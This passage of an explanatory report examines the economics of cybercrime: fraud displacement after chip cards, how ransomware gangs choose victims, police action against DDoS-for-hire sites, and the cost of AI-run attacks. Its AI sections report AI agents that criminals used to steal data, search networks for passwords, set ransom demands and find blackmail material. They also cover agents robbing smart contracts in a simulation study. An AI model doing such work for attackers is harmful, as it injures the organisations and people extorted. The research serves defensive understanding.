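The United States adopted chips about ten years later. From October 2015, a shop that swiped a chip card's stripe instead of reading the chip bore the loss if the card was counterfeit. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve study (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), reports that the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3% in 2015 to 26% in 2016. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total fraud stayed at about 13.5 cents per $100 spent.

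Unlike in Britain, remote fraud grew faster than remote spending. It rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100 spent, so growth in shopping cannot explain all of the increase. At its 2015 rate, remote fraud would have reached only about $3.8 billion in 2016, $0.8 billion less than it did. In-person fraud was about $0.9 billion lower than it would have been at its 2015 rate. At first sight, nearly all the fraud that chips prevented in shops seems to have moved online.

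But remote fraud was already rising before chips were common. On debit cards, it rose from about 9.9 to 16.3 cents per $100 between 2012 and 2015, or roughly 2.1 cents a year. Between 2015 and 2016 it rose by 3.1 cents. If the earlier trend would have continued without chips, then chips account for only about a third of that rise. This comparison is rough, because the two periods come from different surveys and the 2012 figure is based on a single month of data. Gerdes and colleagues also warn against inferring much from two years. Chips probably did push some fraud from shops to remote payments, but the amount could be anywhere from about a third of the fraud prevented in shops to nearly all of it.

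Most American credit card purchases still needed no PIN, and losses on lost and stolen cards rose by 11% in 2016, whereas in Britain they had fallen. Fraud on cards that criminals had applied for in someone else's name, which chips don't prevent, rose from $210 million to $360 million.

Counterfeit losses at shops with chip terminals had fallen 87% by March 2019, according to Visa figures in American Banker's *How payments fraud is becoming more complex and expensive*. The fall across all shops was probably smaller, because a criminal with a copied magnetic stripe could look for a shop that still accepted it.

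### The price of stolen cards

Leaked records from an online shop for stolen card data show how criminals reacted. Aliapoulios and colleagues analysed its sales from January 2015 to January 2019. In that time the shop took in about $104 million from some 68,000 buyers. The median price of data for online fraud rose from $5.46 in 2015 to $14.55 in 2018, while the price of stripe data fell from $15.66 to $12.75. Stripe data from cards with a chip lost half its value within months of the October 2015 change, presumably because buyers expected more of the cards they copied from it to fail.

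Stripe data still brought in 92% of the shop's revenue in 2018. American stores swiped the stripe for 43% of in-person payments that year, which meant many criminals did not need to change their methods. Those who wanted to switch may have struggled to find data, since the shop sold 84% of the data it stocked for online fraud but only 40% of its stripe data. Displacement can limit itself in this way, because criminals who switch bid up the price of what they all need, which raises the attack cost of the alternative.

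At this shop, about 70% of the buyers of data for online fraud also bought stripe data, though the published totals don't show which they bought first. The paper describes the two markets as fairly separate because only 32% of all buyers used both. These figures come from one shop, which may not be typical.

By 2019, remote purchases accounted for 80% of the value of card fraud in Europe, according to the European Central Bank. In Britain, remote purchase fraud caused losses of over £470 million that year, according to UK Finance's *EMV 3DS*. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the sequel to the 2012 study, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value over seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of payments. It also estimated that about half of all property crime was now online, and suggested that crime had moved there instead of falling. The estimate comes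 from surveys of victims, which cannot show whether the online offenders were former burglars or people new to crime.

### How often crime moves

Displacement is less common than the card figures might suggest. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed more than 200 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier, such as better locks or lighting. Of these, 102 had looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits, often in several ways, for a total of more than 570 checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. A check counted if it found any sign of displacement, however slight, so the 26% does not mean that a quarter of the crime moved.

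Offenders switched targets in 33% of the checks for this, switched to another type of crime in 26%, moved to another place in 23% and changed their methods in 22%. In 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, less crime moved elsewhere, on average, than was prevented. Reviews of police work had similar findings. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) judged diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls in nearby areas, more likely than displacement.

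Card fraud may be more prone to displacement than most crimes in these reviews. According to the Center's guide, more displacement can be expected when offenders want money and when a similar crime is readily available, and both are true of card fraud. Diffusion of benefits is also less likely, because fraudsters know that an online shop cannot read a chip. Almost half of the checks for displacement covered only crime moving to another place, usually nearby. The guide also lists internet fraud as a crime that offenders could switch to without researchers noticing.

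But fraud doesn't always move. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no increase in the other crimes they examined. British card fraud also fell in the early 1990s after an earlier set of security measures, from about £165 million a year to £83 million in 1995, even though people were using cards more (Levi and Handley, 2002). It then climbed to nearly £300 million by 2000.

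### When an attack gets cheaper

Chips made one attack more expensive, whereas AI is making attacks on software cheaper. Both change the relative costs of crimes, so AI should draw some thieves from similar crimes to attacks on software. Judging by the British counterfeiters, such moves can take a year or two.

A cheaper attack may give criminals less reason to switch methods than chip cards did, though. A counterfeiter whose cards stop working has to find another method or give up, but a thief who relies on deception can carry on when software flaws become easier to find. AI also makes deception cheaper, so its cost relative to exploiting software flaws may hardly change. Guerette and Bowers's figures are little help here because they reviewed only measures meant to make crime harder. The card figures measure losses rather than offenders, so they can't be used to tell how many new people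 took up fraud.

The card evidence applies more directly to what happens after owners start fixing their software, because the software then becomes harder to attack again, just as cards became harder to copy. Some thieves may turn to deceiving cryptocurrency holders, but some counterfeiters took their copied cards abroad, which suggests that other thieves will keep looking for software that nobody has fixed.

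## How ransomware groups chose between large and small victims

Ransomware became easier over about a decade, as cryptocurrency simplified getting paid and criminals could rent software they could not have written themselves. As it did, gangs that had started with home computers moved on to hospitals, manufacturers and city governments. Easier attacks therefore don't always lead criminals to smaller targets.

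Because ransomware victims decide whether to pay, *V* in the break-even formula here is the ransom a victim would agree to, and *r* is the share of attacks that end in payment.

### From $300 ransoms to millions

Extortion by encryption is older than cryptocurrency. In 1989 the biologist Joseph Popp mailed thousands of floppy disks containing a program that scrambled file names and demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Later extortionists took prepaid vouchers, which kept ransoms small and lost part of their value when resold. CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, also accepted bitcoin and typically demanded about $300. Bitcoin lowered the cost of cash-out, *k*, and raised the share the criminal kept, *m*, because no bank could reverse the payment. It also removed the limit that vouchers had put on ransom size, since a victim could not pay a million dollars in vouchers.

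At first the gangs sent the same program to millions of people and charged them all about the same price, which kept the cost per victim close to zero. But a company that would have paid $100,000 to recover its files got them back for $300, the same price a student paid.

When gangs began attacking businesses, they could still get into networks cheaply. A single team usually wrote the software, carried out the attack and negotiated, with few expenses and modest profits, according to *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) by Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims. From about 2018, groups such as Ryuk spent days or weeks inside one organisation's network and set the ransom by what the victim could afford. The average payment in Coveware's cases rose from about $7,000 in late 2018 to over $230,000 in the third quarter of 2020. Surnow's *Who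 Pays?* lists far larger payments of $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026.

These attacks cost more than mass mailings, so *c* went up, but *V* went up much more. Gangs probably had to choose between large and small victims because they had limited skilled time. Suppose a small firm takes 40 hours of intrusion and negotiation and has an 80% chance of paying $10,000, while a large one takes 200 hours and has a 25% chance of paying $500,000. Attacking the small firm earns an average of $200 an hour, and attacking the large one earns $625. A gang whose members could earn $50 an hour elsewhere would profit from both, but if it is short of skilled people, it will attack only large firms. Cheaper encryption software doesn't change that choice, and easy payment in bitcoin makes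 the large firm more attractive.

Saving skilled time could make the small firm the more profitable target per hour. If a new tool cut the small job to 4 hours and the large one only to 100, the small firm would bring in $2,000 an hour and the large one $1,250. Whether AI endangers small firms more therefore depends partly on whether break-ins and negotiations are easier to automate for small victims than for large ones.

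### Renting the software

Under the affiliate system, also called ransomware-as-a-service, developers write the software and run the websites for payments and threats. Affiliates carry out the attacks and keep most of the ransom. At LockBit, for several years the largest such group, they kept about 80%. Other specialists break into networks and sell the access.

For an affiliate, *m* falls because the developers take a share, but the affiliate doesn't have to pay upfront to write the software. If developing and maintaining the software costs $200,000 a year, a gang that collects four $100,000 ransoms that year spends $50,000 on software for each. Renting it for 20% of each ransom costs $20,000 per ransom, and nothing if the victim refuses to pay.

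Joining a ransomware group also became cheap. When LockBit relaunched in 2025, new affiliates had to pay a deposit of only $500, according to Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (2025). The deposit was tiny next to a typical ransom, so it can hardly have kept many people out. Affiliates still needed the skill to get through a company's network unnoticed, which was harder to rent.

The system also created new expenses. Coveware describes developers paying for access, data storage, hosting and call centres that harassed victims, while affiliates demanded larger shares. Companies kept better backups, and fewer of them paid. Gangs responded by stealing data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it, which pressured even victims who could restore their files.

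Some gangs dropped encryption altogether. For a 2021 campaign, the gang CL0P bought an exploit for widely used file-transfer software, reportedly for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the 100 or more victims paid, bringing in tens of millions of dollars. With 25 payments, the exploit would have cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000 per payment, a small fraction of the ransom. A cheaper exploit would hardly have changed CL0P's choice of victims, though it might have let poorer gangs copy the campaign.

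### Why refusals favour large victims

The share of victims who pay fell from a peak of about 85% in 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*. If an attack costs $10,000 and 85% of victims pay, a gang needs about $11,800 from each payer to break even. At 19%, the rate in the second quarter of 2026, it needs about $52,600. Attacks would have to cost less than a quarter as much to make up for the extra refusals.

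Coveware's recent quarterly figures fluctuate a great deal. Those for 2026 come from its reports *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Most of the payment rates come from *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) by Veeam, which owns Coveware. The amounts and victim sizes for the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the percentage changes Coveware reported a quarter later.

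| Quarter | Median payment | Average payment | Median victim (employees) | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $400,000 | $1.1 million | 285 | 26% |
| Q3 2025 | $140,000 | $377,000 | 362 | 23% |
| Q1 2026 | $300,000 | $680,000 | 500 | 23% |
| Q2 2026 | $150,000 | $1.88 million | 750 | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | $400,000 | $1.03 million | – | just over 20% |

The median victim more than doubled in size in a year, the opposite of the predicted shift to smaller targets. Payments show no such trend, but the payment figures come from few cases. The percentages that Coveware published for industries and company sizes in the second quarter of 2026 are all consistent with a total of 99 cases. If that was the total, only about 19 victims paid, and payments from a few law firms could explain that quarter's high average. Coveware attributes the high average largely to Silent Ransom, a group that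 steals law firms' confidential records.

In the third quarter of 2025, a group called Akira accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases by attacking as many companies as it could, whatever their size. It asked for relatively little, and its victims paid more often than average. Other gangs spent more to attack large companies and demanded higher ransoms, but were paid less often. Coveware expected shrinking profits to push more gangs towards large companies, since only a big ransom can cover the cost of getting into a well-defended network. The Medusa gang, for example, offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom, and later 25%, for access through his work computer.

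### What the totals and victim counts leave out

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated ransomware revenue for 2025 at $820 million, 8% less than in 2024. That decline may disappear as the company identifies more payments. It has already raised its 2024 estimate from $813 million to $892 million and says the 2025 figure may eventually exceed $900 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Even so, revenue for 2025 would remain lower than in 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

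The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose from $12,738 to $59,565 in 2025, which The Record attributes to more gangs pursuing larger victims. But Chainalysis also reported that the number of victims rose by 50% and the share who paid fell from 63% to 29%. These figures imply that there were about 30% fewer payments and that the average payment rose by only about a third. The median rose much more than the average, which suggests that many small payments disappeared. This could be because gangs turned away from small victims or because small victims stopped paying.

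Estimates of how often victims pay differ between sources. For 2024, Chainalysis's payment rate of 63% is about twice Coveware's quarterly rates of 25% to 36%. Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 people in 17 countries, found that 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, with a median payment of $769,000. Sophos left out victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, and Coveware's data covers only victims who hire it. Very small firms rarely hire a negotiator, so the median victim in Coveware's data is probably larger than the median victim overall.

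Most counts of attacks come from leak sites, where gangs name victims and threaten to publish their data. Gangs usually name the victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse to pay. The share of Coveware's clients who refused rose from 64% in the second quarter of 2024 to 81% in the second quarter of 2026. That increase could lengthen the lists by about a quarter even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

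Security companies don't agree on the totals either. For the third quarter of 2026, Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), while Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Check Point's count includes a batch of apparently older cases that a gang called DeadLock published in July.

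### After the police action against LockBit

In February 2024, British and American police and their partners seized LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos and found data that victims had paid LockBit to delete. This gave victims reason to doubt any promise to delete data. A few weeks later the operators of BlackCat, another leading group, disappeared, reportedly with an affiliate's share of a $22 million ransom. Affiliates now had reason to distrust the operators who rented them software.

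Many affiliates joined rival groups or worked alone. Quinn reports that by the third quarter of 2025, Check Point counted a record 85 active groups, 47 of which had named fewer than ten victims. Fourteen of the groups were new, which The Hacker News (2025) interpreted as a sign that affiliates regroup quickly after police action. Chainalysis also found scattered smaller operations, many with software so poor that victims could recover their files without paying.

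The market then became more concentrated for a while. In the first quarter of 2026 the ten largest groups had 71% of listed victims, according to Check Point's *Q1 2026 Ransomware Report* (2026), and LockBit was back in fourth place. By the third quarter the top ten's share had fallen to 49%, the number of groups had risen to 117, and LockBit had dropped out of the top ten. Researchers quoted by Pogorelec suggest that its former affiliates may have found other partners and seen no reason to return.

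The police action probably explains much of the splintering in 2024 and 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for the 42 names that first appeared in the third quarter of 2026, more than two years later. Some of those names may belong to experienced criminals. Coveware's data show no steady move towards working alone. Individuals and very small groups accounted for 6% of cases in the third quarter of 2025, 17% in the second quarter of 2026 and 6% in the third.

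Smaller gangs did not clearly choose smaller victims. Companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a quarter earlier, and those with 100 or fewer made up about 23%. Victim size was more closely related to the method of attack. Attackers tended to deceive staff at large companies and to exploit unpatched software flaws and weak remote access at smaller ones. This fits the unwatched-target prediction fairly well, because a small firm often has nobody whose job is to install updates.

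### AI in extortion

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The AI also analysed the victims' finances to suggest demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. One person did work that would once have needed a team, but still demanded large sums from organisations.

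A year later, a group behind ransomware called Aur0ra gave AI agents stolen logins and had them search victims' networks for more passwords. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports Sophos's finding that the agents worked with little human input and gained control of some networks. Three of those victims later appeared on the group's leak site. People still carried out the original break-in and released the ransomware. The agents therefore did some of the work that had required scarce skilled labor, though Sophos has not published how much time they saved or how often they failed.

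In September 2026, a gang called 3AM stole financial data from a group of British schools (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*). *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes the attack as a mixture of human work and AI agents, the first such case that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. Cheap attacks should endanger poorly protected targets such as schools, but gangs were attacking schools well before they had AI agents.

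AI could also make stolen data more useful for blackmail. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. One model also found evidence of an executive's affair. Searching the whole collection with the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, less than a dollar per employee. At that price, a gang could look for the most damaging secret in every small firm it robs, but a person would still have to collect the money.

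Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported sharp rises in break-ins, often of 30% to 100% (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026). Sophos and Huntress, however, saw no increase over the previous year, and Rapid7 saw more minor intrusions but no increase in severe ones. The survey is weak evidence of whom ransomware gangs chose, because it covers all kinds of attack and most of these firms sell protection against them.

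Although ransomware gangs have a record of pursuing rich victims, Surnow expects AI-run attacks to hurt small and foreign firms most, because the best defensive AI has gone first to a few large organisations. This prediction is plausible, but Coveware's figures don't yet support it.

### Newcomers and the costs that remain

The growing number of groups fits the entry prediction, and at least some offenders seem to be new. When European police broke up a gang called KillSec, they arrested a suspected operator aged 16. The Gentlemen went from 40 listed victims in one quarter to 166 in the next, and the gang's leaked chats showed "how little it now takes" to build a leading gang, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). However, counting group names does not distinguish newcomers from former LockBit affiliates, and no figures show whether the average attacker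 now earns about as much as in legal work.

Revenue per listed victim fell by almost 40% in 2025, according to Chainalysis's first estimate. The fishing analogy predicts lower returns as thieves compete for the same victims, but the gangs also seem to be losing victims' trust. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole data about the customers of Klue, a software company. After a ransom was purportedly paid, a different gang that also had some of the data demanded more money. Each such betrayal makes later victims less willing to pay any gang, even one that would keep its word. New gangs have little reason to protect a reputation they share with all the others, so their entry may lower the payment rate further.

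The remaining-cost prediction also has some support. In October 2026, an American company gave in to a gang's demands, and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." The story comes from the head of a security firm that had turned the company away, but it suggests that collecting ransoms had become the bottleneck for at least one gang. Gangs in that position have good reason to deal with the richest victims first.

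Worries about cashing out seem to affect which currency ransomware gangs choose. They still mostly take bitcoin, although dollar-linked tokens have become common in other cryptocurrency crime. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that issuers can freeze those tokens. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in the same way.

Fear of punishment may affect which countries gangs attack. The Gentlemen deliberately avoid American targets, and the American share of LockBit's victims fell from more than half to 21% after its return, according to daily.dev's *The State of Ransomware*. American police had helped to shut LockBit down, which gave its affiliates a good reason to attack other countries. But The Gentlemen also had a stock of about 14,700 hacked network devices, and a gang may simply attack wherever it already has access.

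## Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

A ransomware gang may avoid a country for several reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the risk of punishment matters. DDoS-for-hire services offer a better test. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with junk traffic until it stops working, and websites have sold these attacks for a few dollars for more than ten years. The attacks stayed cheap and needed no skill, while police in many countries made it riskier to buy or sell them.

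### A few dollars to knock someone offline

DDoS-for-hire sites call themselves stressers, supposedly because they test how much traffic a network can bear, but are better known as booters. A month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20 (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019, *Booting the Booters*). The customer opens an account, pays and enters the victim's address. Each attack usually lasts five to ten minutes, enough to throw an opponent out of an online game or interrupt a school's online exam, but seldom enough to bring down a large, well-protected site.

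Most customers seem to want an advantage in a game, revenge or amusement, so *V* in the break-even formula is whatever the disruption is worth to them. When an attack costs almost nothing, the formula predicts many newcomers and many small victims, and this market had both. According to Verdict, Webstresser, one of the largest booters, had 151,000 registered users and was used for more than 4 million attacks. Sharma, whom Collier and colleagues cite, found that 89% of American victims and 98% of British ones were home users. Many operators had started as customers. Most operators earned very little, although a booter called vDOS reportedly took in more than $600,000 over two years.

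Small obstacles put off many buyers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to bitcoin. Booter operators whom researchers interviewed in 2014 were not yet worried about police action.

### Arrests, sentences and closures

Collier and colleagues measured attacks using five years of data from decoy computers that booters tried to misuse, and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the general growth in attacks and for school holidays. Attacks fell well below the model's prediction five times, each time after a widely reported event.

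| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a teenager over vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
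| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Because the researchers started with the drops in attacks and then looked for causes, they could have mistaken some coincidences for effects. Their decoys also recorded only a third of the Webstresser attacks in a leaked log. But the booters' own attack totals dropped at the same times, which makes an error in the data less likely.

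The two longest falls came after events that made booters harder to find. HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. The December 2018 operation shut two of the three largest booters, and growth did not resume until March, when one of them came back under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) also found that attacks fell after that operation, but by less. Collier and colleagues suspect that it found a smaller fall because it covered only four months and could not adjust for seasonal changes.

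Closing a single booter reduced attacks much less. Attacks began to fall two weeks after the Webstresser seizure and recovered three weeks later. Attacks in the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

In three court cases, harsher sentences did not deter attacks more than milder ones. In April 2017 a British court gave the 19-year-old who ran the booter Titanium Stresser two years in custody, and the number of attacks did not noticeably change. The vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence, and the Mirai author received community service, home confinement and a large compensation order, yet attacks fell after both. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, and note that other events may have disrupted the market around the time of the Mirai sentence. Three cases are too few to rule out an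 effect of severity.

### Warnings to young buyers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show young people in Britain who searched for booters a warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017. On an index that starts at 100 for both countries, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began to grow again a few months after the campaign ended.

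The number of British attacks stayed roughly level during the campaign, which suggests that existing customers carried on while fewer new ones joined. If so, warnings deter some people from becoming customers even when an attack costs almost nothing.

Later campaigns did not repeat this success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing attacks there with attacks in similar countries without advertisements. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones. The advertisements may also have missed many attackers, since at one booter only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. Researchers can see which country an attack hits but not where the customer lives.

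British police were also visiting potential offenders at home in 2018, and Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that these visits, alone or combined with the advertisements, may explain the earlier result. A visit shows that the police know the person's name and address, which makes the risk much more believable than an advertisement does.

Collier and colleagues think the warning advertisements worked by undermining a belief, shared among booter customers, that the attacks were harmless and practically legal. They doubt that the advertisements worked by changing anyone's calculation of risk. But someone who thinks an act is legal doesn't expect to be punished for it, so correcting that belief also raises the expected punishment. Attack counts are consistent with both explanations. In either case, the penalties stayed the same, and the warnings changed whether buyers thought punishment was possible.

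### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Police then tried closing many more sites at once. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked two rounds of seizures using four sets of attack records, visits to the seized web addresses and messages between booter users.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Share that returned | 52% | 100% |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
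| Attacks worldwide | Fell 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No clear change |

Even the 20–40% fall may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already returned once, so those nine probably belonged to the most determined operators.

Booters that returned under new addresses attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, but the total number of attacks still recovered. Two booters that together accounted for over half of self-reported booter attacks had survived both rounds, and new small ones opened. At least a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew where else to go. This displacement between sellers of the same product is about the easiest kind, because the customer only has to type in a different address.

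Twenty-three of the 48 booters seized in December never came back. One operator told customers that the income had become too risky, and another advertised for programming work. Operators with other ways to earn a living had less reason to stay, as Ehrlich's model of legal and illegal work would predict.

The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They received only about 7,000 visits, and interest faded within about a week of its peak, but forum users began telling one another to avoid such sites. The effect resembles that of caller identification in New Jersey, because a buyer who can't tell a real booter from a police one has to treat every unfamiliar site as a risk. Vu and colleagues found that forum users feared arrest more than they had five years earlier and were less likely to describe booters as legal.

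### More warnings, few arrests

Recent operations have combined seizures with warnings on a much larger scale. In December 2024 police seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. In April 2026 authorities from 21 countries seized 53 web addresses, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings by email and letter, according to CyberScoop's *Officials seize 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in ongoing crackdown*. They also obtained data on over 3 million user accounts. Even if each account belonged to a different person, the warnings reached about one user in 40. No evaluation has yet shown whether attacks fell.

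*DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had more than 550,000 users and sold attacks for €25 to €19,999. American authorities had seized one of its addresses in 2022, but the service continued for almost four more years. The department declined to say whether anyone had been arrested.

Vu and colleagues think police action would be a success if it drove out casual customers and left DDoS attacks to a few skilled people. By that standard, it is progress when a booter returns with a tenth of its former visitors, though the rest may have moved to other sites.

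### How rare is punishment?

The usual evidence that cybercriminals go unpunished is an estimate by Third Way, an American think tank, that only three in 1,000 cyber incidents lead to enforcement action against a suspect (*Recap catching the cybercriminal*). According to Lawfare, Third Way divided the computer-crime arrests that American federal agencies reported in a year by the number of incidents. In Britain, a law firm found that prosecutors charged someone in less than 1% of the 17,900 hacking cases reported in 2018, according to Information Security Buzz.

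Both estimates predate the large operations of the 2020s. Third Way's *The need for better metrics on cybercrime* acknowledges that the American data are incomplete. Many victims never report the crime, partly because they doubt anyone can help, according to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). Counting the unreported crimes would lower the rate of punishment further.

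An offender's chance of being caught may be much higher than three in 1,000, because one person can commit many crimes. If ten people carry out 100 attacks each and police arrest three of them, police have made only three arrests per 1,000 attacks but have caught 30% of the attackers. The lower figure is the right one for calculating the expected punishment for a single attack, and the higher one is right for studying someone's decision to take up the crime.

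Some cryptocurrency thieves go to prison. Ilya Lichtenstein stole almost 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. American agents arrested him in New York in 2022, and a court sentenced him to five years in 2024. Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer who also lived in New York, took more than $12 million from two decentralised exchanges in 2022 by exploiting their smart contracts. Police arrested him about a year later, and he received a three-year sentence. A public payment record can still lead to an arrest years after a theft, but we can't tell from these cases how many similar thieves escaped.

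### Teenagers, sheltered gangs and state hackers

The chance of punishment varies widely between offenders, which an average rate doesn't show. A teenager who buys an attack on a classmate usually lives where the police can reach them and takes few precautions. Vu and colleagues found that under 3% of visits to seized booters came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's IP address. Once police have a booter's customer database, they can often identify the teenager easily, and a police visit takes far less work than a trial.

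The chance of hearing from the police can then be well above three in 1,000. After the Webstresser seizure, Europol announced that 250 British users would receive visits or warnings. If 5% of the site's registered users were British, roughly the British share of visits to the booters seized in 2022, those 250 would be about one in 30 of its British users.

A gang faces a much smaller risk of arrest if its country refuses extradition. According to TechTarget, the defendants in every significant cybercrime conviction of recent years were in countries that cooperated with American extradition requests, and most were affiliates or mid-level operators. Gang leaders in countries that refuse extradition therefore have little to fear unless they travel abroad or their government changes its policy.

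The booter data offer some support for this difference. Attacks on American and most European targets fell after the Webstresser arrests, while the fall in Russia was too small to be statistically significant. Collier and colleagues attribute this to Russia's attitude to extradition. But attacks on Russian targets fell by 37% after the British vDOS sentence, which should have given people in Russia little reason to worry. The paper's results for Russia after the December 2018 operation are also inconsistent, with a significant fall of 33% in a table but no significant fall in the text.

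Hackers who work for a government have its protection, so they are unlikely to be arrested unless they travel. Other countries can still make their attacks more expensive. In October 2026 the United States seized tools that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used to look for software flaws and to send deceptive messages to chosen victims (Woollacott 2026, *US seizes vulnerability scanning and spear phishing tools used by China-sponsored hackers*). The seizure raises the attack cost *c* in the break-even formula but leaves *q*, the chance of punishment, near zero.

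### What a small risk does to a small crime

Suppose a thief spends $10 on the attack and $40 on cashing out for each theft, keeps everything stolen and would pay $50,000 to avoid being caught. With no risk of punishment, the break-even value of a theft is $50. If the chance of being caught is three in 1,000, Third Way's rate, the expected punishment is $150 and the break-even value rises to $200. If the chance is 1%, the break-even value is $550.

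In the invented population of targets used earlier, a break-even value of $550 would protect the three-quarters of targets that hold only $500, but would hardly reduce total losses. A risk of punishment that can deter small thefts would barely affect someone who can steal $5 million. Even an expected punishment of $20,000, as in the earlier example of a $100,000 theft, would be only 0.4% of that amount.

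Cheaper attacks make this effect stronger. With a $10 attack, a 1% risk multiplies the break-even value by 11. If the attack cost $1,000, the same risk would raise the break-even value by about half, from $1,040 to $1,540.

Automation could cancel much of this, though. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance each year of being caught and losing $50,000, however many thefts he commits. His expected punishment is $5,000 a year, or $500 per theft if he commits ten and $5 if his software commits 1,000. The risk would probably rise with the number of victims, since each theft leaves more evidence, but it may not rise a hundredfold. Small thefts could then be worthwhile for an established thief with good software but still too risky for a beginner who expects to manage only a few.

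## What an AI-run attack costs

The break-even formula requires a figure for the attack cost, *c/r*, and the figures used so far were invented. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much it costs to find and exploit flaws with AI agents. Many of them studied smart contracts, because the money in a contract shows how much its flaws are worth to an attacker. Researchers can also copy a blockchain onto their own computers and test attacks on the copy without harming anyone.

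### Robbing contracts in simulation

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study for Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. They collected 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models then tried to rob a copy of each, with up to an hour per attempt and eight attempts per contract. Together, the models robbed 207 of the contracts, taking $550 million in simulated money.

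Accounts of many of those thefts may have been in the models' training data. But the models also exploited 19 of the 34 contracts that thieves had hit after that data ended, for up to $4.6 million. Two flaws accounted for 92% of that sum, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

All of these contracts had a flaw, but a real thief also has to pay to check sound ones. In October 2025, to measure profit, the researchers ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain over six months, keeping only recently traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

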